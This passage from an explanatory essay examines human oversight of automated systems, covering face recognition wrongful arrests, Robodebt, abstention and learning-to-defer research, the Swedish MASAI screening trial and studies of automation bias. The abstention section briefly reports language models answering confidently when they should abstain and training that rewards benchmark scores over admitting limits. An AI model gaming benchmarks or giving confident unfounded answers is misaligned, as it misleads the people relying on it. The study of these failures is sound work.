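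A similarity score does not reflect where the parts of an image came from. If only 60% of the submitted face belongs to the suspect, the software might still report 95% confidence in a match. That figure would apply to the edited picture, but an officer could easily think it applied to the suspect.

Sketches depend on what a witness remembers, how the witness describes it and how an artist draws it. By 2019, at least half a dozen US police departments allowed face recognition searches using sketches. In *Sketch Based Face Recognition* (2013), Klum, Han and colleagues used a commercial program to search 10,000 photographs for the person in each sketch. The right person was among the 200 most likely candidates about 4% to 7% of the time, depending on the type of sketch.

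Reviewing the candidates afterwards can't solve this problem, because here too the reviewer depends on the same evidence as the machine. An analyst can compare each candidate with the sketch but can't tell whether the sketch resembles the culprit.

Recent wrongful arrests show how police can repeat an error while appearing to check it. In 2025, investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, searched for a man who had sold a stolen car. The software rated Jalil Richardson an 85% match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

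The only other investigative step that Reason identified was a photo line-up, which police showed to the witness and the witness's brother. The American Civil Liberties Union, a legal advocacy group, argues in a related lawsuit that a false match makes such a line-up unreliable, because the software selects an innocent person who looks like the culprit and police then add photographs of people who resemble that person, not the culprit. The innocent person may well look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, so a witness who picks them adds little independent evidence. The sheriff's office disputes that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest.

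Something similar happened to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom police in Fargo, North Dakota, wrongly suspected of bank fraud. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that an officer appears to have relied on the match and on basic comparisons with her social media accounts and driving licence photograph. These comparisons mostly rechecked whether two faces looked alike. Her bank records, by contrast, showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time.

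The ACLU's lawsuit concerns another man, Dillon, whom police arrested after a search with grainy surveillance footage. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, he told police he had been more than 300 miles away. But the published accounts don't establish that every wrongful arrest began with a poor photograph. In other cases, a clear photograph might have produced the same false match, and the main failure was that nobody looked for independent evidence before the arrest.

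The ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 after false face recognition matches. This count can't establish how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because many police searches and their consequences never become public.

A 2024 settlement in Detroit requires officers to have evidence independent of a machine's lead before they seek an arrest warrant, according to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. Police in Western Australia may not arrest someone solely because a live camera system produced an alert. North Dakota had no law on the use of AI in police investigations when Biometric Update reported on the Lipps case in 2026.

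A written rule may not be enough. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest lawsuit against a Florence detective to proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the complaint alleges that the detective relied solely on a face recognition match, even though department policy already treated matches only as leads. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated match, but has not yet decided whether the detective is liable.

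These requirements concern what officers do with a match. They don't by themselves prevent an officer from submitting a lookalike's photograph.

### What patients leave out

An input can also mislead a system by leaving something out. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2025 and later published in *Nature Medicine*, members of the public described medical scenarios to chatbots and decided what was wrong and what to do. The models did much better when researchers gave them the complete scenarios than people did with the help of the same models, partly because people often left out details the models needed.

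Someone might tell a chatbot about a bad headache without saying that it began suddenly. They may not know that this matters, and unlike a form, a chat message has no empty field to remind them. A doctor would probably ask. The model may be able to interpret this detail correctly, but it can't do so if the person leaves it out.

This makes tests on complete written cases a poor guide to how well a chatbot will serve patients. Choosing the relevant facts is a large part of a doctor's work, and in these tests someone has already done it. When a patient's description is incomplete, the model's answer may still look reasonable, because it could be a good answer to the description it was given.

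### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation chooses an unsuitable source and stops checking individual cases. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. The scheme used simple automation without machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission into the scheme described a rigid system of business rules that could take only predefined actions on the data it received.

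A person's benefits depended on their income in each fortnight, but the government had annual income figures from the tax office, which the scheme spread evenly over the year. An expert report for the royal commission, which its author summarised on Austaxpolicy, concluded that this averaging was completely flawed. Averaging assumed stable earnings, which was unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

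Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then studies on benefits for the next six months and correctly reports having no income during that time. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing, so the student appears to have concealed A$13,000.

The tax figure in this example is correct, but it is the wrong kind of figure for calculating what the student was entitled to in a particular fortnight, so checking its accuracy would not help. A compliance officer could have discovered the problem by asking for payslips or calling the employer, but repeating the calculation would only have confirmed the false debt.

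Before the Robodebt scheme, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the automated scheme was meant to make as many interventions in a week as the department usually made in a year. With the same staff, officers would have had only about 2% as much time for each file, so the department could hardly have met this target and kept the old checks.

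AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the scheme's Online Compliance Intervention phase. The commission also reported that the government issued debts based on incorrect or misapplied data without any review. It regarded the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

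The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports. That averages roughly A$4,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the legal rules for calculating income. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020, the government settled a class action and decided to cancel all debts that relied on averaging.

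Restoring the officers' checks would probably have prevented many of the false debts, provided the officers had time to obtain better evidence. But averaging would still have been an unlawful way to calculate a debt. The scheme's designers had to correct that themselves, and they had years of complaints to alert them to the problem.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Input standards are the most direct remedy for unsuitable photographs. A police department could require a minimum number of pixels and a minimum visible share of the face, and forbid searches that use photographs of lookalikes or features taken from other people. It could also keep the original image and a list of every edit, so that a defence lawyer could see what the software compared. Anyone reviewing a match should use the original, because comparing a candidate with an edited picture repeats any error the edit introduced.

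There is a good case for excluding sketches. In the test by Klum and colleagues, excluding them would have deprived police of a correct candidate in at most about 7% of searches, and police would have had to pick that person out of a list of 200. A minimum quality for photographs is harder to set, because a stricter standard prevents some false matches but also rejects some pictures that would have identified the culprit. The Florence case gives reason to doubt that a policy will have much effect unless someone enforces it.

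Some departments have required two analysts to choose the same candidate independently. This can catch one analyst's careless choice, but the same picture may mislead both. The Eurasia Review article proposes a better test of the evidence for an arrest, which is to disregard the match and ask what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the crime. Under this test, Richardson's time cards and Lipps's bank records would have counted against an arrest, and a witness's choice of the software's candidate from a line-up would count for little.

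Published accuracy figures can obscure the need for such checks. Western Australia Police reported that a 2026 trial scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. An officer responding to an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which was almost 4% of the time. Dividing the incorrect alerts by all the faces scanned instead gives an error rate of 0.0009%. These figures come from live cameras, so they don't show how reliable searches with poor or edited photographs are.

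Medical chatbots could ask structured questions rather than rely on patients to know what matters. Before suggesting a cause for a headache, for example, a chatbot could ask when it began, how quickly it developed and whether the patient has a fever. This resembles the repeated exchange that Chiodo and colleagues favour. Bean and colleagues' study shows that patients' omissions matter, but it doesn't establish that a fixed list of questions will bring out the right details. Patients can still misunderstand a question, and a long list may lead them to answer carelessly or give up.

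The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document their assumptions and data sources when they develop programmes like Robodebt, and seek legal advice on their data exchanges with the tax office. It also called for independent scrutiny of the rules in automated systems and a clear way for people to have decisions reviewed. Documenting the data sources could have drawn attention to the use of annual income before the government sent any debt notices. The commission based these recommendations on what went wrong and had not tested them.

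It also recommends that an agency document its criteria for excluding people from a compliance programme and, where technically possible, include the exclusion mechanism in the system's specification. The system would then enforce this limit on its intended use automatically, so employees would not have to remember to apply it. Similarly, a hospital could program its network to hold back scans of patients who recently had neurosurgery, but this works only if someone has recorded the operation where the software can find it.

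*Deep Ignorance* offers some evidence on how to design automatic rejection. The list of key terms took little computing power to apply, but it flagged many harmless documents. In the last phase of training, the classifier readmitted nearly half of the documents that the list alone would have discarded. A quick first check followed by a more careful one can therefore keep much useful material. With patients or benefit claimants, the second check might be a person who can phone and ask for better data.

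That person needs enough time to do it. If a hospital automatically rejects blurred scans but assigns nobody to read them, a patient who was too confused to lie still could wait longer than everyone else.

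## Deciding when the system produces an output and in what form

After an AI system receives suitable data, people can still limit what it does with them. They can decide in advance which cases it should run on, what kinds of output it may produce, how high a score must be to trigger action, and which cases it must pass to a person. Such rules work even when no reviewer is paying attention, but a badly chosen rule causes the same mistake in every case it covers.

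The simplest control is not to run the system. A housing office might have its staff handle every application from someone fleeing violence, because income records contain little information about what that person needs. The office then avoids all the system's errors in those cases but also loses its correct answers.

The office could also restrict which kinds of output take effect automatically. If the system may approve applications but must send every proposed refusal to a person, a reviewer can catch wrong refusals before they take effect, but nobody checks the approvals. That makes sense if an overpayment is easier to put right than a family's loss of its home.

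Another choice is whether the system shows one answer or several. A longer list leaves more of the decision to the person but takes more time to check, and it helps little if the person can't tell the options apart, as when a police analyst compares a sketch with 200 similar faces.

### Setting a threshold

Many systems produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alert or other action. Suppose the haemorrhage software estimates that a scan has a probability p of showing a bleed, and the hospital considers a missed bleed ten times as harmful as a false alarm. An alert is worthwhile when 10 × p is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the hospital considered the two errors equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

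This calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the scans scored at 9% show a bleed. A software update can change which scans the same threshold flags. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. With either version, a clinic that gave extra attention only to scans scored at 10 would have given none to the scans of more than half the women with interval cancers.

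A system with a single threshold answers yes or no in every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a system with two thresholds. It answers no when the score is below the lower threshold, answers yes when it is above the upper one, and passes the cases in between to a person.

### Abstaining when unsure

In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Researchers have studied the trade-off between errors and abstentions since the 1950s. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the standard version, in which an error has a penalty of 1 and every abstention has a fixed penalty c. The system should then answer only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. For example, if the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer when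 it is at least 90% sure.

The invented housing system makes 48 errors in 1,000 applications, and a reviewer who hurries through all 1,000 leaves about 29 of them. Suppose instead that the system refers only its 200 least certain cases, which contain 34 of the errors. The reviewer can then spend five times as long on each case in the same number of hours. If this lets them catch 80% of the errors while still wrongly changing 1% of the correct outputs, they miss about 7 errors and add about 2. Another 14 errors are among the 800 unreviewed cases, so about 22 remain in total.

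| Arrangement | Cases a person reads | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 48 |
| Hurried review of every case (catches 60%) | 1,000 | about 29 |
| Careful review of the 200 least certain (catches 80%) | 200 | about 22 |
| Review of the same 200 with no better catch rate (60%) | 200 | about 29 |
| Careful review of 200 cases picked at random (catches 80%) | 200 | about 42 |

The benefit depends on two assumptions. If the reviewer is no more accurate with fewer cases, the office saves four-fifths of the reading but has as many errors as before. If the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the referred cases are effectively a random sample, and most errors never reach the reviewer. An office that cut the reviewer's hours by 80% because of the referrals could lose all of the improvement in accuracy.

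The 14 confident errors are the main weakness of this design. Some may come from faulty income figures, since a mistyped payslip can lead to as confident an output as a correct one. Referring more cases would bring some of these errors to the reviewer but leave less time for each case. The office could also have someone read a random 100 of the 800 confident cases. On average this would find fewer than two of the 14 errors, so it would correct few of them, but repeating it every month would let the office estimate how many it was missing.

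A company may advertise that its system refers 20% of cases to people. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that a referral rate alone doesn't show whether the arrangement is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to the referred cases. In the example, the same 20% rate leaves anywhere from 22 to 42 errors.

Language models make abstention harder because they should withhold more than low-confidence answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates wrong answers from questions that a model shouldn't answer, such as those with a false premise. If a tenant asks why the office cancelled a payment that it never cancelled, a model might confidently give a plausible reason. The usual method is to withhold an answer when the model's estimated uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold, but this doesn't reliably detect faulty questions.

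AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets, tests whether models abstain when they should. It mixes unanswerable questions with answerable ones so that a model can't score well by always declining. *EARS* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often responded on this benchmark when they should have abstained. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes such failures partly to training that rewards models more for high benchmark scores than for recognising their own limits.

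Researchers have made some progress in getting models to abstain from answering. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, reconstruct the question that a model's written reasoning seems to address and compare it with the question the user asked. If the two differ too much, the model abstains. The method did better than the alternatives in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain with a fixed "I don't know". Ordinary software can recognise a fixed phrase, so an organisation could automatically send these questions to a person.

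### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

Designing a system to abstain whenever its confidence is low assumes that the person who takes over will do better. Madras and his co-authors give the example of a program for detecting melanoma that performs badly on a type without pigment. The program should pass such cases to a doctor who is good at recognising them, but if the doctor is even worse, it should answer even when its confidence is low. The same applies when a decision-maker is biased against a group, since referring more of that group's cases would expose the group to more of the bias.

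"Predict Responsibly: Improving Fairness and Accuracy by Learning to Defer" (2018) proposes training the system to consider a person's strengths and weaknesses when deciding whether to pass a case to them. It also proves that this is equivalent to selective prediction, in which the system abstains when it is too uncertain, if the person's expected loss is the same in every case. Learning to defer therefore has an advantage only when people are better at some cases than at others, which is nearly always true.

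Mozannar and Sontag gave the idea a firmer mathematical basis. Their design has a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the person. If all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer when:

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right | case)

Training the classifier by itself, then estimating both probabilities and comparing them, can fall short, as Mozannar and Sontag show. In their illustration, a simple classifier can't handle two groups of cases well at the same time, and an expert is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one. Their method treats "defer" as an additional answer and, during training, rewards it only when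 the expert was right.

An organisation therefore needs a record of its experts' past decisions along with the correct answers. It may not have one, and experts' performance also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. A rule based on their average performance would refer too many cases to them later in the morning and possibly too few at the start.

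Mou and colleagues have the system track whether the expert was right on recently referred cases and defer less when the expert's accuracy falls. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates fatigue from how much work the person has already done. Both groups report better results than with methods that assume constant expert performance. But feedback can be slow or missing. In the housing office, it might take months to find out that a decision was wrong, and by then the reviewer will have recovered from that afternoon's fatigue.

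Most of this evidence comes from simulations. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Mou and colleagues tested their system with simulated experts, some of which matched the accuracy curves of real annotators. Simulated experts answer the same way whether or not the system has just withheld an answer, so these tests can't show whether that would affect a real expert's judgment.

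### How clinicians respond to an abstention

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and the clinicians had to decide which to treat.

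The clinicians worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI system that scored each condition. Half of these six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld the marked predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the system abstained far more accurately than a real one could.

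| For the conditions with marked predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the conditions the system scored may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference properly.

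These were online cases with no real patient at risk, and clinicians might take more care on a ward. Still, the result undermines the assumption behind most simulations that a person who receives a referred case will decide it as if there were no AI. It may also matter that the system withheld its score for one condition while showing scores for the others, because clinicians have less to misread when a system shows no output for a referred case.

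### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest test of routing by score in this area is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this standard procedure or to reading with help from the AI system Transpara between April 2021 and December 2022.

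Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The system also flagged roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists were told to recall the women concerned for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The 0.7% of examinations that the software failed to score went through standard reading.

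The trial's designers also controlled the form and timing of the output. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, because the designers wanted them to be more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist chose to display them, and radiologists were instructed to do so only at the end of the reading.

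| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) published that analysis as *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, and the trial continued.

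The radiologists could reject the system's output, and they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the flagged top group. If the flag had triggered a recall automatically, about 400 more women would have been recalled, in addition to the 1,110 whom the radiologists did recall. Some of the 400 may have had cancer, but Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms low.

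Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a statistical uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's requirement of showing that AI was at most 20% worse, but did not show that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

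Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear before the next round (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Chance differences between the groups may explain part of this gap. Otherwise, most of the additional cancers would have surfaced later or not at all. Many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and screening with AI did not find more of the low-grade, non-invasive kind that most often leads to unnecessary treatment. It is therefore plausible that AI helped detect dangerous cancers earlier, but the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

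MASAI tested routing, visible scores and marks on the image together, so how much each contributed is unknown. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different use of the same kind of score in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set score went to a joint discussion, even if neither had picked it out. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%, and think differences in the software or in how it was built into the reading might explain why MASAI did better.

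The result supports using a score to decide where a second expert should look. It is much weaker evidence for leaving cases to a machine, because at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, including those with the lowest scores. MASAI therefore had no cases like the 800 housing applications that no person saw. Its score measured the risk of cancer rather than the system's uncertainty about its own answer, so the trial didn't test abstention either.

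The study's conditions were also favourable. Eleven of the sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, all the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, and the programme already recalled few women. Most offices that decide on housing or benefits don't have two experts per case, so they have no second reading to save. They also lack an equivalent of the cancer registry, which let the researchers count the women whom screening had wrongly cleared. If a housing office wrongly refuses someone who never appeals, it may have no record of the error, and so no way to tell whether its threshold is set correctly.

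## Whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

A routing rule can send the right cases to a reviewer, but the reviewer still has to recognise which outputs are wrong.

### How a reviewer catches an error

To catch a wrong output, a reviewer needs a view of the case that doesn't come from the system. A radiologist can form one by reading the scan, and a housing officer by checking the applicant's payslips. The reviewer compares this view with the output and, if the two differ, decides which to trust.

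Deciding when to override an accurate system is difficult because a reviewer's disagreement is weak evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 98% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they would disagree about 164 times, and the system would be right in 147 of those. A reviewer who overrode the system at every disagreement would correct 17 of its 20 errors but add 147 new ones. If the system were right only 80% of the time, they would disagree in about 290 cases, and the reviewer would be right in 170 of them.

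A reviewer who knew only these figures should therefore always defer to the more accurate system, and would then catch none of its errors. To do better, they need some sign of which disagreements to take seriously, such as a fact the system lacked or experience of the cases in which it fails. Looking for such signs takes effort, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which summarises research on people who rate AI output, describes over-reliance as often a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit.

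Deference can turn into automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might report a bleed because the software flagged a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. The radiologist might miss an unflagged bleed that they would have seen without the software.

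### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

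The table gives the results by readers' experience. The group sizes come from RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Readers' accuracy on the wrong suggestions is their catch rate. The last column applies the formula for remaining error to the 40 test mammograms, 30% of which had a wrong suggestion.

| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate share of ratings still wrong |
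|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the five very experienced readers did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. All three groups also changed about a fifth of the correct suggestions to wrong ratings. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the very experienced readers had behaved the same way, they would have raised the share of wrong ratings to about 20%. A rating one step away from the reference counts as wrong even where it might not change what happens to the patient, so these errors may be less serious than they sound.

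Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for needless tests. But the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without suggestions. The figures also don't estimate what happens in a clinic, because no patient was at risk and nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong.

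There is less evidence on errors of omission. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the prompts. This suggests that the prompts led readers to miss almost half of the cancers they could otherwise have found. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

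One possible cause is that the software's marks change where people look. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that a radiologist who sees the marks only after an initial reading can first make their usual systematic search, whereas marks shown from the start may alter that search. This is a reason to hide the marks at first, as the Swedish screening trial did.

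In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system acted as first reader and a person as second. The second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 observations. The AI had also missed it in 32 of the 45, and in the other 13 it had flagged the cancer correctly but the person dismissed the flag. Most of the missed lesions were small masses or subtle asymmetries, so some of the 32 may have been hard for anyone to see, and a shared miss is not always an error of omission. The second reader still gave no protection in those cases. The 13 dismissals show that distrust of a correct output can also harm a patient.

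### Rare errors, fluent text and hidden cases

Researchers put many errors into their tests because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, whereas screening in the AI group of the Swedish trial found cancer in about one woman in 157. Reviewers in ordinary work can go a long time without seeing a serious error, and their attention may lapse, as the Uber operator's did. When errors are rarer, a reviewer who disagrees with the system is also more likely to be wrong, as the arithmetic above shows. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use than in these experiments. But the experiments may also exaggerate the total harm from automation bias, because they give people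 so many wrong outputs to follow.

Fluent text can also be hard to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the image, but *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that checking a written diagnosis can take almost as much reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently.

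Xu and colleagues studied how nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, says that written explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The explanations made the AI more convincing either way. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. Xu thinks experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas people with less knowledge treat it as part of the evidence.

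A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have been misled. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it did not. They tended to feel more confident when the tool was on, but this confidence was unrelated to whether the tool was right.

Some errors never reach a reviewer. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a later test on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians could see the false alarms, but missed cases produced no alerts, so even perfect handling of every alert would not have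 shown how many patients the model was missing. A hospital can find missed cases only by examining patients the model did not flag.

### A system that gradually failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when a system that worked well stops working. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which was another sign of a malfunction.

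Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half classified each sound themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Schlicker and colleagues expected fewer wrong answers to be accepted in the second group, because the second group had to form an independent view.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block of recordings to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse with the AI than the AI would have done alone. Later they did better than the failing system, so they were rejecting some of its wrong answers. But they still did worse than they would have without it.

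The participants who judged first could see when the AI disagreed with them, but they changed correct answers to match it. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% for the participants who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, this difference is not strong evidence that judging first makes people worse, but it gives no support to the idea that it helps.

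There were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong in the last block, so physicians were right whenever they disagreed with it. Someone who realised this could have scored 100% by giving the opposite of the AI's answer. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed reduced reliability.

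The participants seem to have doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers fell faster than trust in the AI, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to blame their own judgement. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since deferring to an accurate system is sensible. But the participants kept deferring after the system had changed and no longer matched the description they were given.

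The rate at which physicians disagreed with the system could have warned them, though it was hard to notice one case at a time. A physician who is right 80% of the time should disagree with a system that is right 96% of the time on about two recordings in ten. If the system is always wrong, they should disagree on eight. Few people keep such a count in their heads, but software can easily do so if reviewers record an answer before they see the output. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes that hospitals evaluate rates of disagreement and override as safety indicators, and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated them for this purpose. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better able than a treating physician to detect a malfunction.

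The experiment compressed a failure into one sitting and gave participants little information about the patient. A real malfunction could be subtler and intermittent, while a real physician would also consider the patient's other symptoms. Doctors at work might therefore notice more or less than these participants did.

### Whether training protects physicians

An obvious response is to teach reviewers that AI systems make mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. One randomly chosen group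 received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

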